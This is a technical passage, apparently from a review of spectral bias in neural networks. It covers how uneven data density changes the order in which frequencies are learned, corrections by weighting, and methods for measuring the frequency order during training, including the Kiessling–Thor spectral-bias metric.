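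For a constant density, only $\hat\rho_0 = 1$ is nonzero, and the error at each frequency decays independently. With one of the eight points missing, the coefficients that link frequencies 1 and 3 have size 1/7. A network learning a pure sin(x) therefore picks up some of frequency 3 on the way.

### Multiplying by the square root of the density

The weighting that Luo and colleagues use in their bounds for deep networks makes the identity exact again. With $\rho$ now scaled to integrate to 1,

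$$L = \int |h-f|^2\rho\,dx = \int\left|\sqrt\rho\,h-\sqrt\rho\,f\right|^2dx = \int|\hat h_\rho-\hat f_\rho|^2\,d\xi,$$

where $\hat h_\rho$ and $\hat f_\rho$ are the transforms of $\sqrt\rho\,h$ and $\sqrt\rho\,f$. The last step is Plancherel's theorem, and there are no cross terms.

The cost is that these are the frequencies of the weighted functions. Suppose the density is proportional to $(1+0.5\cos x)^2$, which is nine times as high at its peak as at its lowest point. A residual of sin(3x) then becomes

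$$(1+0.5\cos x)\sin(3x) = \sin(3x)+0.25\sin(2x)+0.25\sin(4x),$$

up to a constant. A ninth of the squared error now counts towards frequencies 2 and 4, although the residual contains neither. A density with a sudden jump is worse, because the jump gives every weighted function a tail that falls only as $1/k$. This is why the bounds for deep networks require $\sqrt\rho$ to be smooth.

As a density, a training set is a collection of spikes, which have no usable square root. The identity therefore holds for the distribution the data come from, and only approximately for a finite sample. Luo and colleagues' numerical example did not test the correction, because it used 300 uniformly sampled points, for which the weight is constant.

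They also prove a version that keeps the ordinary frequencies and does not need a smooth $\sqrt\rho$. It bounds the share of the change in the network's output, rather than in the loss, that comes from frequencies above a cutoff $K$. Early in training this share is at most $CK^{-m}$, but only for $m$ up to $s-1$ instead of $2s-1$. The smaller range of $m$ does not weaken the result for tanh networks with a smooth target, but it leaves no bound for ReLU networks.

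### Weighting the samples

Luo and colleagues' repair changes only the description of training. Yu, Yang and Townsend, in *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data*, change the loss itself:

$$L_c = \sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,r(x_i)^2.$$

The positive quadrature weights $c_i$ are chosen so that $\sum_i c_i\,g(x_i)$ is close to the integral of $g$ when $g$ varies slowly. For data drawn at random with density $\rho$, the weight $c_i$ is roughly proportional to $1/\rho(x_i)$. The weighted loss then approximates the squared distance between output and target over the whole circle or sphere. By Parseval's theorem, that squared distance is a sum of squared errors over the ordinary frequencies.

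Multiplying one wave by the conjugate of another gives a wave at the difference of their frequencies, so weights that separate all frequencies from $-M$ to $M$ must integrate waves correctly up to frequency $2M$. On the seven points, positive weights can do this for $M=1$, but no weights can do it for $M=2$. The full set of eight points separates all frequencies from $-3$ to $3$. For $M=1$, the weights with the smallest sum of squares give the two points beside the gap 1.8 times their original weight of 1/8. They also increase the overlap from 1/7 to 1/3 between frequencies that are three to five apart.

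Yu and colleagues' main theorem concerns a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and bias terms, of which training changes only the hidden layer. The inputs lie on a circle or sphere, and the target contains no frequency above $M$. After $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the square root of the weighted loss is, with high probability,

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{M}(1-2\eta\lambda_k)^{2t}\,\|f_k\|^2+\varepsilon_1(t)}+\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_3(t).$$

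Here $f_k$ is the part of the target at frequency $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue for evenly spread data. Each frequency component decays at the rate it would have on even data, apart from three errors. $\varepsilon_1$ contains the cross terms that the weights do not remove, $\varepsilon_2$ comes from treating waves as exact eigenfunctions of the weighted kernel, and $\varepsilon_3$ comes from finite width and a nonzero initial output. More width and smaller initial weights make $\varepsilon_3$ as small as desired, while $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ vanish as the quadrature improves.

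They may vanish slowly. If the weights are exact up to frequency $\ell$ and the target's components have height at most 1, the bound on the second error is

$$|\varepsilon_2| \le C\,\frac{M^2}{\ell}\sum_{k=0}^M\frac{1}{\lambda_k},$$

with a constant $C$ that the theorem leaves unspecified.

The experiment used 1,140 points on a circle, with 100 spaced evenly around it, 40 more on one arc, and 1,000 more on an arc covering a fifth of the circle. The weights were exact up to frequency 55, and the target was the sum of $\sin(k\theta)$ for $k$ from 1 to 9. For these values the bound is about $1{,}270\,C$, while the square root of the initial loss is about 5.3 if the output starts at zero. Unless $C$ is very small, the theorem guarantees nothing here, so the evidence has to come from the training run.

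Yu and colleagues trained two networks with 50,000 hidden units, one on the weighted loss and one on the ordinary averaged loss. They compared each output with the target on 100 evenly spaced points, which kept cross terms out of the measurement. The preference for low frequencies was clearer with the weighted loss, and the ordinary loss did not reliably produce it. In a separate test with the weighted loss, the time to learn a single wave grew roughly as the square of its frequency, as it does on evenly spaced data.

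This supports the correction, but it also means results about the weighted loss do not describe a network trained in the usual way. The crowded fifth of the circle holds 89% of the points but receives only about a fifth of the total weight, so the weighting makes noise in the few labels elsewhere count for much more.

### How density changes learning speed

Under the ordinary loss, a network learns faster where data are dense. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, calculated how much faster for the same kind of ReLU network on a circle. They assumed a density that is constant within each of several regions. Differentiating the eigenfunction equation six times reduces it to

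$$g''(x) = -\frac{\rho(x)}{2\pi^2\lambda}\,g(x),$$

with $\rho$ again averaging 1. (The derivation first assumes that the density repeats every half turn, a restriction that preprocessing the data can remove.) Within one region, $g$ is a sinusoid whose local frequency $k$ satisfies

$$k^2 = \frac{\rho}{2\pi^2\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac1\lambda = \frac{2\pi^2k^2}{\rho}.$$

The local frequency of each eigenfunction is therefore proportional to $\sqrt\rho$, so it is higher where the data are denser. Because the error along an eigenfunction decays at a single rate, learning frequency $k$ where the density is $\rho$ takes time proportional to $k^2/\rho$. For a pure wave on the whole circle, their Theorem 1 bounds the number of steps by at most order $k^2/\rho_{\min}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\rho_{\min}$ is the lowest density.

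One test of the formula used three equal regions with densities in the ratio 1:2:4. A network was trained on sin(kx) for various $k$, and the training time, measured separately for each region, grew as $k^2$ in all three.

| relative density | local frequency within one eigenfunction | predicted speed | measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.89 |

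The agreement is within 3%. Numerical eigenfunctions for a smoothly varying density followed the same pattern, as did those for the kernel of a ten-layer network. A convergence theorem also covers deep networks of finite width, but it requires a width of order $n^{24}$ for $n$ data points, so it can hardly explain networks of practical size.

The network still learns low frequencies first within any region of constant density, but there may be no single order for the whole input space. In the experiment with 1,140 points, the crowded arc is 51 times as dense as the sparsest part of the circle. By the $k^2/\rho$ rule, the network learns frequency 7 on that arc about as soon as it learns frequency 1 in the sparsest part. This probably explains why the ordinary loss gave no reliable order in that experiment.

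Early stopping becomes less selective for the same reason. If a smooth signal carries high-frequency noise, the network may fit the noise in dense regions before it has learned the signal in sparse ones. In an example by Basri and colleagues, the network took 40 epochs to fit the low frequency in the sparse half, and by then it had fitted most of the high frequency in the dense half. Some of this is reasonable, since denser samples can determine higher frequencies. The highest frequency that samples can determine grows in proportion to $\rho$, whereas the highest frequency the network learns by a given time grows only as $\sqrt\rho$.

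### Inputs with many dimensions

Basri and colleagues had no formula for the eigenfunctions on an ordinary sphere. They conjectured that in $d$ input coordinates the learning time grows as $k^d/\rho_{\min}$, and tested this with $d=3$ by giving the two hemispheres different densities. The time did grow roughly as $k^3$, but for density ratios of 2, 3 and 4, the network learned the denser hemisphere only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as fast. They attribute the shortfall to sensitivity to sampling, but all three results are close to the density ratio raised to the power 0.8, which suggests a systematic effect.

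Quadrature weights quickly become impractical. An exact rule generally needs at least as many data points as there are independent harmonics to integrate. For CIFAR-10, the harmonics of degree 2 alone far outnumber the 50,000 training images, and even a rule exact up to degree 2 would separate only degrees 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating the density around each point and weighting by its inverse, which takes less computation but is less accurate. Their test on digit images avoids the problem because it weights frequencies across the pixels of the network's output rather than response frequencies. Experiments on the response frequencies of image classifiers therefore rely on projection or filtering.

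The residual equation still holds for any set of inputs, so the error in each eigenfunction of a fixed kernel decays at its own rate. But the eigenfunctions are guaranteed to be waves only when the data is uniform, as *Spectral methods* (2026) notes. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026), which studies networks that map one function to another, similarly finds that each frequency has its own learning rate only if each eigenvector is a single sine wave. In its fully connected networks, the eigenvectors had similar average frequencies and their learning rates hardly differed.

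Uneven data also leaves the overall decay of the eigenvalues unchanged. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel Functions* that the $i$-th largest eigenvalue of a deep ReLU network's kernel falls as $i^{-(d+1)/d}$ for inputs in $d$ dimensions, provided the input density is reasonably regular and falls off fast enough far from the origin. By a simpler lemma, if one density is everywhere between $c$ and $C$ times another, each of its ranked eigenvalues is also between $c$ and $C$ times the other's eigenvalue of the same rank.

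However, the ranking does not identify which pattern each eigenvalue belongs to. With densities in the ratio 1:2:4, the formula of Basri and colleagues gives ranked eigenvalues only 7% lower than for evenly spread data, yet the time needed to learn the same wave differs fourfold between regions. The theorem of Li and colleagues also keeps the dimension fixed while $i$ grows without limit, so it provides little information about the leading eigenvalues for images.

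For those, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, propose a replacement for waves. They describe each image by its coordinates along the principal directions of the data, the perpendicular directions in which the images vary most. The approximate eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data, in these coordinates. A product with degree $\alpha_i$ in direction $i$ has eigenvalue

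$$\lambda_\alpha \approx c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the variance in direction $i$, $|\alpha|$ is the total degree, and $c_{|\alpha|}$ depends on the kernel.

Degree alone no longer determines the order in which the network learns patterns. Suppose two directions have variances 1 and 0.05, and $c_2$ is a tenth of $c_1$. The quadratic pattern in the first direction has eigenvalue $0.1c_1$ and the linear pattern in the second has $0.05c_1$, so the network learns the quadratic one first. This still fits the idea that slowly varying functions come first, because the linear pattern reaches its full height over a much narrower range of inputs, rising by about 4.5 per unit of input. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) similarly describes spectral bias in very deep networks as a preference for the principal modes of the dataset, with low frequencies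 as a special case.

Karkada and colleagues tested the predicted order of learning on three-layer ReLU networks whose kernels changed during training, using polynomial targets on images like those in CIFAR-10. The eigenvalues predicted the order well, but training time grew as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, whereas a fixed kernel would give $\lambda^{-1}$. They have proved the eigenvalue formula only for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, and *Learning between the peaks* (2026) still states a version of it as a conjecture. The formula requires $c_{|\alpha|}$ to fall quickly with degree and, for ReLU kernels, data that vary in many directions. It agreed well with results for photographs but less well for simpler data such as handwritten digits and tables, whose coordinates are further from Gaussian.

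## Measuring the order during training

For a function of one variable, Fourier transforms of the network's output during training show directly which frequencies it has learned. When the inputs are images, computing the full transform is infeasible, so researchers have used several partial measurements.

### The procedure for one variable

1. Sample the target at evenly spaced points over a whole period, with more than two points per cycle of the highest frequency of interest.
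2. Compute the target's coefficients $\hat f_k$ and choose the frequencies where they are clearly above zero.
3. At regular intervals during training, evaluate the network at the same points and compute $\hat h_k$.
4. For each chosen frequency, plot the relative error $\Delta_F(k) = |\hat h_k-\hat f_k|/|\hat f_k|$ against the training step.

The second step, looking only at peaks in the spectrum, avoids dividing by coefficients that are nearly zero. Xu and colleagues gave another reason for it in 2018. A mismatch between the two ends of the interval causes spectral leakage, which distorts the small coefficients most.

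*CFNN* (2026) uses much the same measure. It divides the residual's power by the target's at each frequency, which gives $\Delta_F(k)^2$, and averages these ratios separately below and above a quarter of the maximum frequency. However, an average of ratios can depend mostly on a few frequencies where the target has almost no power. The relative error may also rise with frequency only because the target's power falls.

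The subtraction has to come before taking sizes. If the output contains a wave of the right height with a phase error of $\varphi$, then

$$\frac{|\hat h_k|}{|\hat f_k|} = 1, \qquad \Delta_F(k) = 2\,|\sin(\varphi/2)|.$$

A phase error of 60° gives a relative error of 1, the same as leaving the wave out, even when the ratio of amplitudes is exactly 1. The same sideways shift causes a larger phase error at higher frequencies. On the interval from 0 to 1, shifting the output by 0.005 causes a phase error of 9° at frequency 5, which gives a relative error of 0.16, and a phase error of 90° at frequency 50, which gives a relative error of 1.41.

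Rahaman and colleagues recorded only the ratio of each wave's size in the network's output to its size in the target. A ratio of $q$ means that the relative error lies between $|1-q|$ and $1+q$. A ratio of 0.05 therefore shows that the network has not learned the wave. A ratio of 1 allows any relative error from 0 to 2, so the loss is needed to determine whether the network has learned the wave. By Parseval's theorem, a loss near zero rules out large phase errors.

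Measurements on the training points also need a check on a finer grid. On 128 evenly spaced points, a wave with 105 cycles has the same values as an upside-down wave with 23, so a network could fit the samples with either. *A Structured Dictionary Perspective on Implicit Neural Representations* (2021) tests for this by training networks on 128 samples of a 23-cycle wave and computing the spectrum of their output on 256. *Learnable Spectral Activations* (2026) checks the output on a second grid halfway between the training points. Giving a network with sine activations higher-frequency waves as inputs improved its fit on the training grid but made it much worse at the midpoints.

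### Experiments on sums of waves

In the three-wave example of Xu and colleagues, the relative errors fell in order of frequency, but the waves had equal heights, which makes this an easy case. In 2018, Xu and colleagues had used a harder target, $\sin(x)+2\sin(3x)+3\sin(5x)$ rounded to the nearest multiple of 2. The rounding creates steps in the target and adds small peaks to its spectrum. They trained a tanh network with four hidden layers on 600 points between −10 and 10. The first four peaks converged in order from low to high frequency, even though the sine waves in the original sum get taller as frequency increases.

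Rahaman and colleagues tested more frequencies at once. Their first experiment used the target

$$\lambda(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} A_i\sin(2\pi k_i z+\varphi_i), \qquad k_i = 5, 10, \dots, 50,$$

with 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 and random phases $\varphi_i$. The network had six layers of 256 ReLU units and trained for 80,000 steps on the full dataset. They computed its spectrum every 100 steps and averaged the results over ten runs with different phases. In one version all the heights $A_i$ were 1, and in the other they rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50.

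The network learned the lower frequencies first in both versions. The second version is the stronger evidence because frequency 50 starts with 100 times as much squared error as frequency 5. A network that removed the largest part of the loss first would have learned the frequencies in the opposite order.

All three experiments used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts each parameter's step size according to its recent gradients. The rates from the neural tangent kernel apply to plain gradient descent, so the experiments test the order but not the rates. Xu and colleagues report the same order with plain gradient descent on several simpler functions, including $|x|$ and $x^2$.

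Rahaman and colleagues tested how a network's design affects the frequencies it learns by training networks on a single spike at $x = 0.5$. A spike has equal power at every frequency, so any decline in the output's spectrum comes from the network. After 60,000 steps, deeper networks had fitted noticeably more of the high frequencies, while extra width helped much less. Raising the limit on the size of the weights also helped, which is consistent with the argument that high frequencies need steep slopes. A tight limit kept the network from learning high frequencies at all.

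### Random changes to the parameters

Rahaman and colleagues' second experiment found that low frequencies survive random changes to the parameters better than high ones. They trained the same six-layer network on waves of equal height with frequencies from 10 to 50, then moved its parameters a fixed distance in a random direction. They repeated this for 100 directions, averaged the size of each Fourier coefficient, and divided by its size before the change.

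They interpret the result as a sign that high frequencies require finely tuned parameters, so the settings that produce them occupy a small volume of parameter space. In support, they prove that among parameter settings within a fixed limit on size, the share that gives a coefficient above some threshold $\epsilon$ at some frequency above $k$ is at most of order $k^{-\Delta-1}$. Here $\Delta$ is the same direction-dependent number as in their bound on learning speed. But the proof works at frequencies so high that no setting reaches the threshold and the share is zero, so it does not explain the difference between frequencies 10 and 50.

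The experiment is also weaker evidence about learning speed than it may seem, because a frequency's robustness after training does not establish how fast it was learned. For a small random change, the average squared change in $\hat h_k$ is proportional to the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, because both are sums of squared derivatives. If $\lambda_k$ were still smaller at high frequencies, as it is in an untrained wide network, the high frequencies would have been more robust than the low ones. So either training had changed these derivatives, or the random changes were too large for derivatives to describe.

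### One direction through a set of images

For inputs with 784 pixels, even the coarsest grid has too many points for a full Fourier transform. The simplest substitute is to fix one direction in the input space and measure only the frequencies along it.

Xu and colleagues chose the first principal direction $\mathbf p$, along which the images vary most. The position of image $\mathbf x_j$ along this direction is the single number $\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf x_j$, and the coefficient of the labels $y_j$ is

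$$\hat y_k = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n y_j\,e^{-2\pi i k\,(\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf x_j)}.$$

The same formula applied to the network's outputs gives $\hat h_k$, and the relative error follows as before. A 2018 test of this method used squared error and 10,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each dataset was used to train a fully connected tanh network and a convolutional ReLU network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The label spectrum was largest at low frequencies, and in all four cases the selected peaks converged roughly from low to high frequency. The same order also appears in later runs with cross-entropy.

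The target in these runs was the class number, from 0 to 9. That numbering is arbitrary in CIFAR-10, so renumbering the classes would change the spectrum without changing the task.

A more basic weakness is that measuring along one direction captures very little of a function of 784 variables. For example, if the data are evenly spread in two variables, all the coefficients of $\sin(20x_2)$ along $x_1$ are zero, although the function varies rapidly with $x_2$. The images are also unevenly spaced along $\mathbf p$, which mixes the measured errors at different frequencies.

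Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2020), in *Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization, and the Spectral Bias of DNNs*, argue that a Fourier transform of the whole dataset cannot be very accurate because images are sparse in their input space. They instead draw a short line in a random direction through each of 500 images, evaluate the network at 128 evenly spaced points on each line, and average the 500 power spectra. This method needs no labels, and the points can be as close together as desired. However, it measures the spectrum of the network's output rather than the residual, so it cannot show whether the network has learned the right high frequencies.

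Their results also show that the spectrum does not always keep moving towards high frequencies. In image classifiers trained with 10% of the labels shuffled, the high-frequency share rose while the networks memorised the wrong labels, then fell even though the networks still remembered them. In a small test with data on two lines, the high frequencies kept growing along the lines and faded only away from them. Random directions mostly lead away from the data, so measuring along them can miss how the network behaves on the data.

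### False low frequencies in the parity function

The parity function, which a tanh network of Xu and colleagues failed to learn from 200 of its 1,024 points, shows how large the false low frequencies from sparse data can be. Its true spectrum has an exact formula. Along the diagonal, where the frequency is the same number $k$ for all ten inputs, the size of the coefficient over all 1,024 points is

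$$|\hat f(k)| = |\sin k|^{10},$$

with $k$ now in radians per unit. This is 1 at $k = \pi/2$, 0.03 at half that frequency, and 0 at $k = 0$.

Over a random sample of 200 points, the positive and negative products no longer cancel at low frequencies, which leaves a false coefficient with a typical size of about 0.06. Below $k \approx 0.86$, which covers more than half of the range, this false coefficient is usually larger than the true one.

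A network can still recover after learning false low frequencies. Zhou, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network*, trained a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units on 20%, 50% or 80% of the same 1,024 points, again with squared error. The test loss rose at first and fell later, a delay known as grokking. With half of the points, the network first learned the false low frequencies, which then faded as it fitted the high ones, and the spectrum of its output over all 1,024 points approached the true one. Its outputs eventually had the correct sign on every test point, although the test loss had not reached zero. With more training data, the test loss began to fall earlier.

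The two experiments differ in activation function, depth and initial weights, so it is unclear why only one network recovered. But the later result shows that a preference for low frequencies does not by itself make parity unlearnable from part of the data.

Zhou and colleagues produced the same effect with one variable. They trained a network on 65 points from sin(6x), deliberately including 20 where it nearly equals sin(x) and 10 where it nearly equals sin(3x). The output looked like sin(x) after 2,000 epochs and matched sin(6x) after 35,000. When the 65 points were evenly spaced, the output did not go through the sin(x) stage.

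Measuring the spectrum only at the training points can mislead. In this example, the output's low-frequency coefficient on the 65 training points stayed about the same from epoch 2,000 to the end, even though the slow wave that first produced it disappeared. Later, the coefficient came from the fast wave sampled at unevenly spaced points. Only the spectrum on a dense grid showed the slow wave disappearing.

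### Smoothing the labels

Xu and colleagues' second method for images avoids choosing a direction. It splits the labels into a smooth part and a remainder, and does the same to the network's outputs. The smooth part at image $\mathbf x_i$ is a weighted average of the labels of all images, with more weight on those nearby:

$$y_i^{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{C_i}\sum_j y_j\,e^{-|\mathbf x_i-\mathbf x_j|^2/2\delta}, \qquad y_i^{\text{high}} = y_i-y_i^{\text{low}},$$

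where $C_i$ is the sum of the weights. This works because averaging with a Gaussian weight multiplies each Fourier coefficient by another Gaussian, which is close to 1 at low frequencies and close to 0 at high ones. For evenly spread data the factor at frequency $k$, in radians per unit, is $e^{-\delta k^2/2}$. The two relative errors are

$$e_{\text{low}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i|y_i^{\text{low}}-h_i^{\text{low}}|^2}{\sum_i|y_i^{\text{low}}|^2}}, \qquad e_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i|y_i^{\text{high}}-h_i^{\text{high}}|^2}{\sum_i|y_i^{\text{high}}|^2}}.$$

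In their squared-error run on MNIST, Xu and colleagues trained a tanh network with hidden layers of 400 and 200 units and one output per digit, without a softmax. They repeated the measurement for a range of filter widths. At each width they show, $e_{\text{low}}$ fell much faster than $e_{\text{high}}$.

The width has to vary because no single value is obviously right. Suppose a network has learned sin(x) perfectly from the three-wave target and nothing else:

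| $\delta$ | factor at $k=1$ | factor at $k=3$ | factor at $k=5$ | $e_{\text{low}}$ | $e_{\text{high}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.99 |

The low-frequency error is more than four times as large in the first row as in the second, although the network is the same. With many input variables, the useful range of widths can also be narrow. If $\delta$ is too small, each image's average includes almost nothing but its own label, and if it is too large, every image gets the same average. At any width, the method gives one number for all directions together and cannot show the order in which the network learns individual frequencies.

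Xu and colleagues added a second test, which compares the network's output with the smoothed labels. If the network learns low frequencies first, its output should approach the smoothed labels and then move away towards the real ones. With more smoothing, this turning point should come earlier. Both predictions held for the MNIST run but failed for an artificial example that fitted high frequencies first.

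However, a learner with no preference passes this test too. Suppose the output is always a fraction $s$ of the target, with $s$ rising from 0 to 1 at every frequency together. Its squared distance from the smoothed target is

$$\sum_k\left(e^{-\delta k^2/2}-s\right)^2|\hat f_k|^2,$$

which is smallest when $s$ equals the average of the Gaussian factors, weighted by the target's power. For the three-wave target, that happens at $s = 0.63$ for $\delta = 0.1$ and at $s = 0.30$ for $\delta = 0.5$. The distance falls and then rises, and heavier smoothing brings the turning point forward, exactly as predicted for a network that prefers low frequencies. So the second test excludes learning high frequencies first but not learning all frequencies at the same speed. The comparison of $e_{\text{low}}$ with $e_{\text{high}}$ does separate the two, because without a preference they would be equal.

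### Adding noise of a known frequency

Rahaman and colleagues took an indirect route in their third experiment. They added a wave to the labels and watched how it affected the loss on held-out images with clean labels, the validation loss. The clean target $\tau_0$ was 0 or 1 for two classes of MNIST digits, and the training target was

$$\tau_k(\mathbf x) = \tau_0(\mathbf x)+\beta\sin(k\|\mathbf x\|).$$

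The wave depends only on the length $\|\mathbf x\|$ of the list of pixel values, so its crests are spherical shells around the blank image, and it varies in every direction from that image. The same six-layer ReLU network was trained on this target with squared error.

The best validation loss got worse as the height $\beta$ of low-frequency noise increased, but hardly changed with the height of high-frequency noise. With high-frequency noise, the validation loss dipped early in training and then rose, and the dip became more pronounced as the frequency increased. As in the early-stopping example, the network learns the clean labels before the high-frequency noise. It learns low-frequency noise at the same time as the clean labels, so early stopping can't prevent it from fitting that noise.

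The experiment compares slow noise with somewhat faster noise and does not test very high response frequencies. One of the higher frequencies was $k = 0.5$, which gives a wavelength of $4\pi$, or about 12.6. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no image has a length above 28, so noise at this frequency completes just over two cycles between a blank image and a completely white one.

Xu and colleagues object that adding noise contaminates the labels. The objection is fair, since the experiment shows when the network learns an artificial wave but gives little evidence about the order in which it learns the components of the real labels. An advantage of adding noise is that the experimenter knows its frequency exactly, which is not true of any component of the real labels.

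### Eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel

To find out what happens at the dip, Rahaman and colleagues needed a spectrum for functions on MNIST images. Their fourth experiment replaces waves with the eigenvectors of a matrix that records how close each pair of images is:

$$K_{ij} = e^{-\|\mathbf x_i-\mathbf x_j\|^2/\sigma^2}.$$

This Gaussian kernel is separate from the network's own neural tangent kernel. Each eigenvector $v_n$ assigns one number to each image, and the coefficient of a function $f$ is the sum of products

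$$\tilde f[n] = \sum_i f(\mathbf x_i)\,v_n(i).$$

When the eigenvectors are sorted by decreasing eigenvalue, the early ones vary slowly between nearby images and the later ones vary quickly. For 50 evenly spaced points on a line, the eigenvectors closely resemble sine waves of increasing frequency, so an eigenvector's position $n$ in this order can stand in for its frequency.

The noise in this experiment was a sum of all $N$ eigenvectors with weights $(n/N)^2$. An eigenvector a tenth of the way along the list had a weight of 0.01, and the last had a weight of 1, so nearly all the noise was in the high-frequency eigenvectors. After about 200 iterations, the network's spectrum matched that of the clean labels, and the validation loss was at its lowest. The network then fitted the later eigenvectors, and the validation loss rose while the training loss kept falling.

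This links the dip to the order of learning much more directly than the validation loss does. But the validation set consisted of the training images with their clean labels, so the experiment shows that the network filters out noise, not that it performs well on new images. The ranking also depends on the width $\sigma$, and a pattern counts as slow if it changes little between images that have similar pixel values. Like the added waves, this method relies on noisy labels.

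### Data on a complicated curve

Rahaman and colleagues also found that high frequencies can become easier to learn when the data lie on a complicated curve. They placed 1,000 points on a flower-shaped curve in the plane,

$$\gamma_L(z) = \left(1+\tfrac12\sin(2\pi Lz)\right)\big(\cos 2\pi z,\ \sin 2\pi z\big),$$

with $L$ petals, or a plain circle if $L = 0$. As $z$ goes from 0 to 1, the point travels once around the curve. The target was a sum of ten waves in $z$, with frequencies 20, 40 and so on up to 200 and equal heights. The network received only the two coordinates of each point and trained on squared error for 50,000 steps.

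The curves had 0, 4, 10 or 16 petals, and all had the same labels. The network learned the high frequencies sooner on curves with more petals, and its loss fell faster. More petals had the same benefit in a two-class version trained with cross-entropy.

The reason is that the target's frequency along the curve differs from the frequency the network needs in the plane. Moving along the curve at velocity $\gamma'(z)$ through a plane wave with frequency vector $\mathbf k$, one meets crests at the rate

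$$l = \gamma'(z)\cdot\mathbf k.$$

On the circle the speed is always $2\pi$, so a target with 200 cycles needs a plane frequency of at least 200 radians per unit length. On the 16-petal flower the speed reaches about 51 along the sides of the petals, where a plane frequency of 25 is enough. The flower is about five times as long as the circle, so most of the 200 cycles are much more spread out. But at the notches between petals the speed falls to about 3, and the target would need a plane frequency of 400 there.

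The finding is consistent with spectral bias, because the network still learns low frequencies in its input space first. But it means the order depends on the coordinates used to measure frequency. If images lie near a curved surface, a function can vary rapidly along that surface and still vary slowly as a function of the pixels.

Rahaman and colleagues looked for this effect in images by training a network to fit random numbers. One set of inputs was MNIST digits rebuilt from 64 numbers by an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. The other was points in a flat 64-dimensional space. The network fitted the random numbers more easily on the digits. But the two sets also differ in how their points are spread, so curvature may not be the only cause.

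### A single number for spectral bias

All these measurements leave someone to choose frequencies, a direction or a filter width. Kiessling and Thor (2022), in *A Computable Definition of the Spectral Bias*, remove most of that choice by letting the target set the cutoff between low and high. Their starting point is the fraction of variance unexplained, the variance of the residual divided by the variance of the target:

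$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{Var}(r)}{\text{Var}(f)} = E_{\text{low}}+E_{\text{high}}.$$

To split it, they subtract the averages of the target and the residual, multiply both functions by the square root of the data density $p$, and apply Plancherel's theorem. $E_{\text{low}}$ is the part of the error at frequencies up to a cutoff $\omega_0$, and $E_{\text{high}}$ is the rest. The cutoff is the frequency at which each side contains half of the target's variance. The spectral bias is then

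$$SB = \frac{E_{\text{high}}-E_{\text{low}}}{E_{\text{high}}+E_{\text{low}}}.$$

The difference between the high- and low-frequency errors, divided by their sum, lies between −1 and 1 and is 0 when the two errors are equal. A value of 0.8 means that 90% of the remaining error is at high frequencies. Because the target has the same power in both frequency ranges, comparing the two errors is equivalent to comparing squared relative errors, so a target with weak high frequencies does not distort the result.

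For the target sin(x) + sin(3x), an output of zero gives $SB = 0$. If the relative error falls to 0.1 at frequency 1 and 0.8 at frequency 3, then $E_{\text{low}} = 0.005$, $E_{\text{high}} = 0.32$ and $SB = 0.97$. Relative errors of 0.001 and 0.008 would give the same value, because $SB$ measures the relative imbalance between low- and high-frequency error, not the size of the error.

Kiessling and Thor give two ways to compute it. With evenly spaced samples, an ordinary discrete Fourier transform is enough. For scattered samples they extract the low part with a filter that has a sharp cutoff, which turns the calculation into a sum over pairs of data points:

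$$E_{\text{low}} \approx \frac{1}{N^2\,\text{Var}(f)}\left(\frac{\omega_0}{\pi}\right)^{d}\sum_{i,j}\frac{r_p(x_i)\,r_p(x_j)}{p(x_i)\,p(x_j)}\prod_{m=1}^d\text{sinc}\big(\omega_0(x_j^m-x_i^m)\big).$$

Here $r_p$ is the residual with its average subtracted, multiplied by $\sqrt p$; $x^m$ is the $m$-th of $d$ coordinates; and sinc(u) is sin(u)/u. *Spectral methods* describes this as a refinement of the earlier ways of studying high-dimensional functions.

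One test of both methods used a function of one variable with a wide spectrum, $e^{-x^2/2}$ times the sine integral of $100x$. A ReLU network with five layers of 64 units trained with squared error on 4,096 points from a Gaussian distribution. The two methods gave almost identical values, about 0.7 throughout training, so high frequencies made up about 85% of the error. For a colour photograph, with pixel position as the input, the value rose above 0.8 after 2,000 epochs.

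$SB$ levelled off because the low-frequency error stopped shrinking faster than the high-frequency error. If the error at every frequency had kept decaying at a fixed rate, with lower rates at higher frequencies, the slowest components would eventually have made up nearly all the error, and $SB$ would have approached 1. Mini-batch noise and changes in the kernel are possible causes of the plateaus.

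$SB$ should be read alongside the overall error, because a network with a lower $SB$ can fit the target less well. In a comparison of networks with one, two, four and eight layers, each with 1,024 hidden units in total, the deeper networks had a larger spectral bias but a smaller overall error, and they fitted the high frequencies better in absolute terms.

The definition has only two bands, so it cannot show whether the network learned frequency 3 before frequency 5 if both are above the cutoff. The first method needs an even grid fine enough to avoid aliasing, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The second needs no grid, but its computation grows with the square of the number of data points, and it requires the density at each point. Replacing the true density with an estimate made little difference in a test on one-dimensional Gaussian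 data, where density is easy to estimate.

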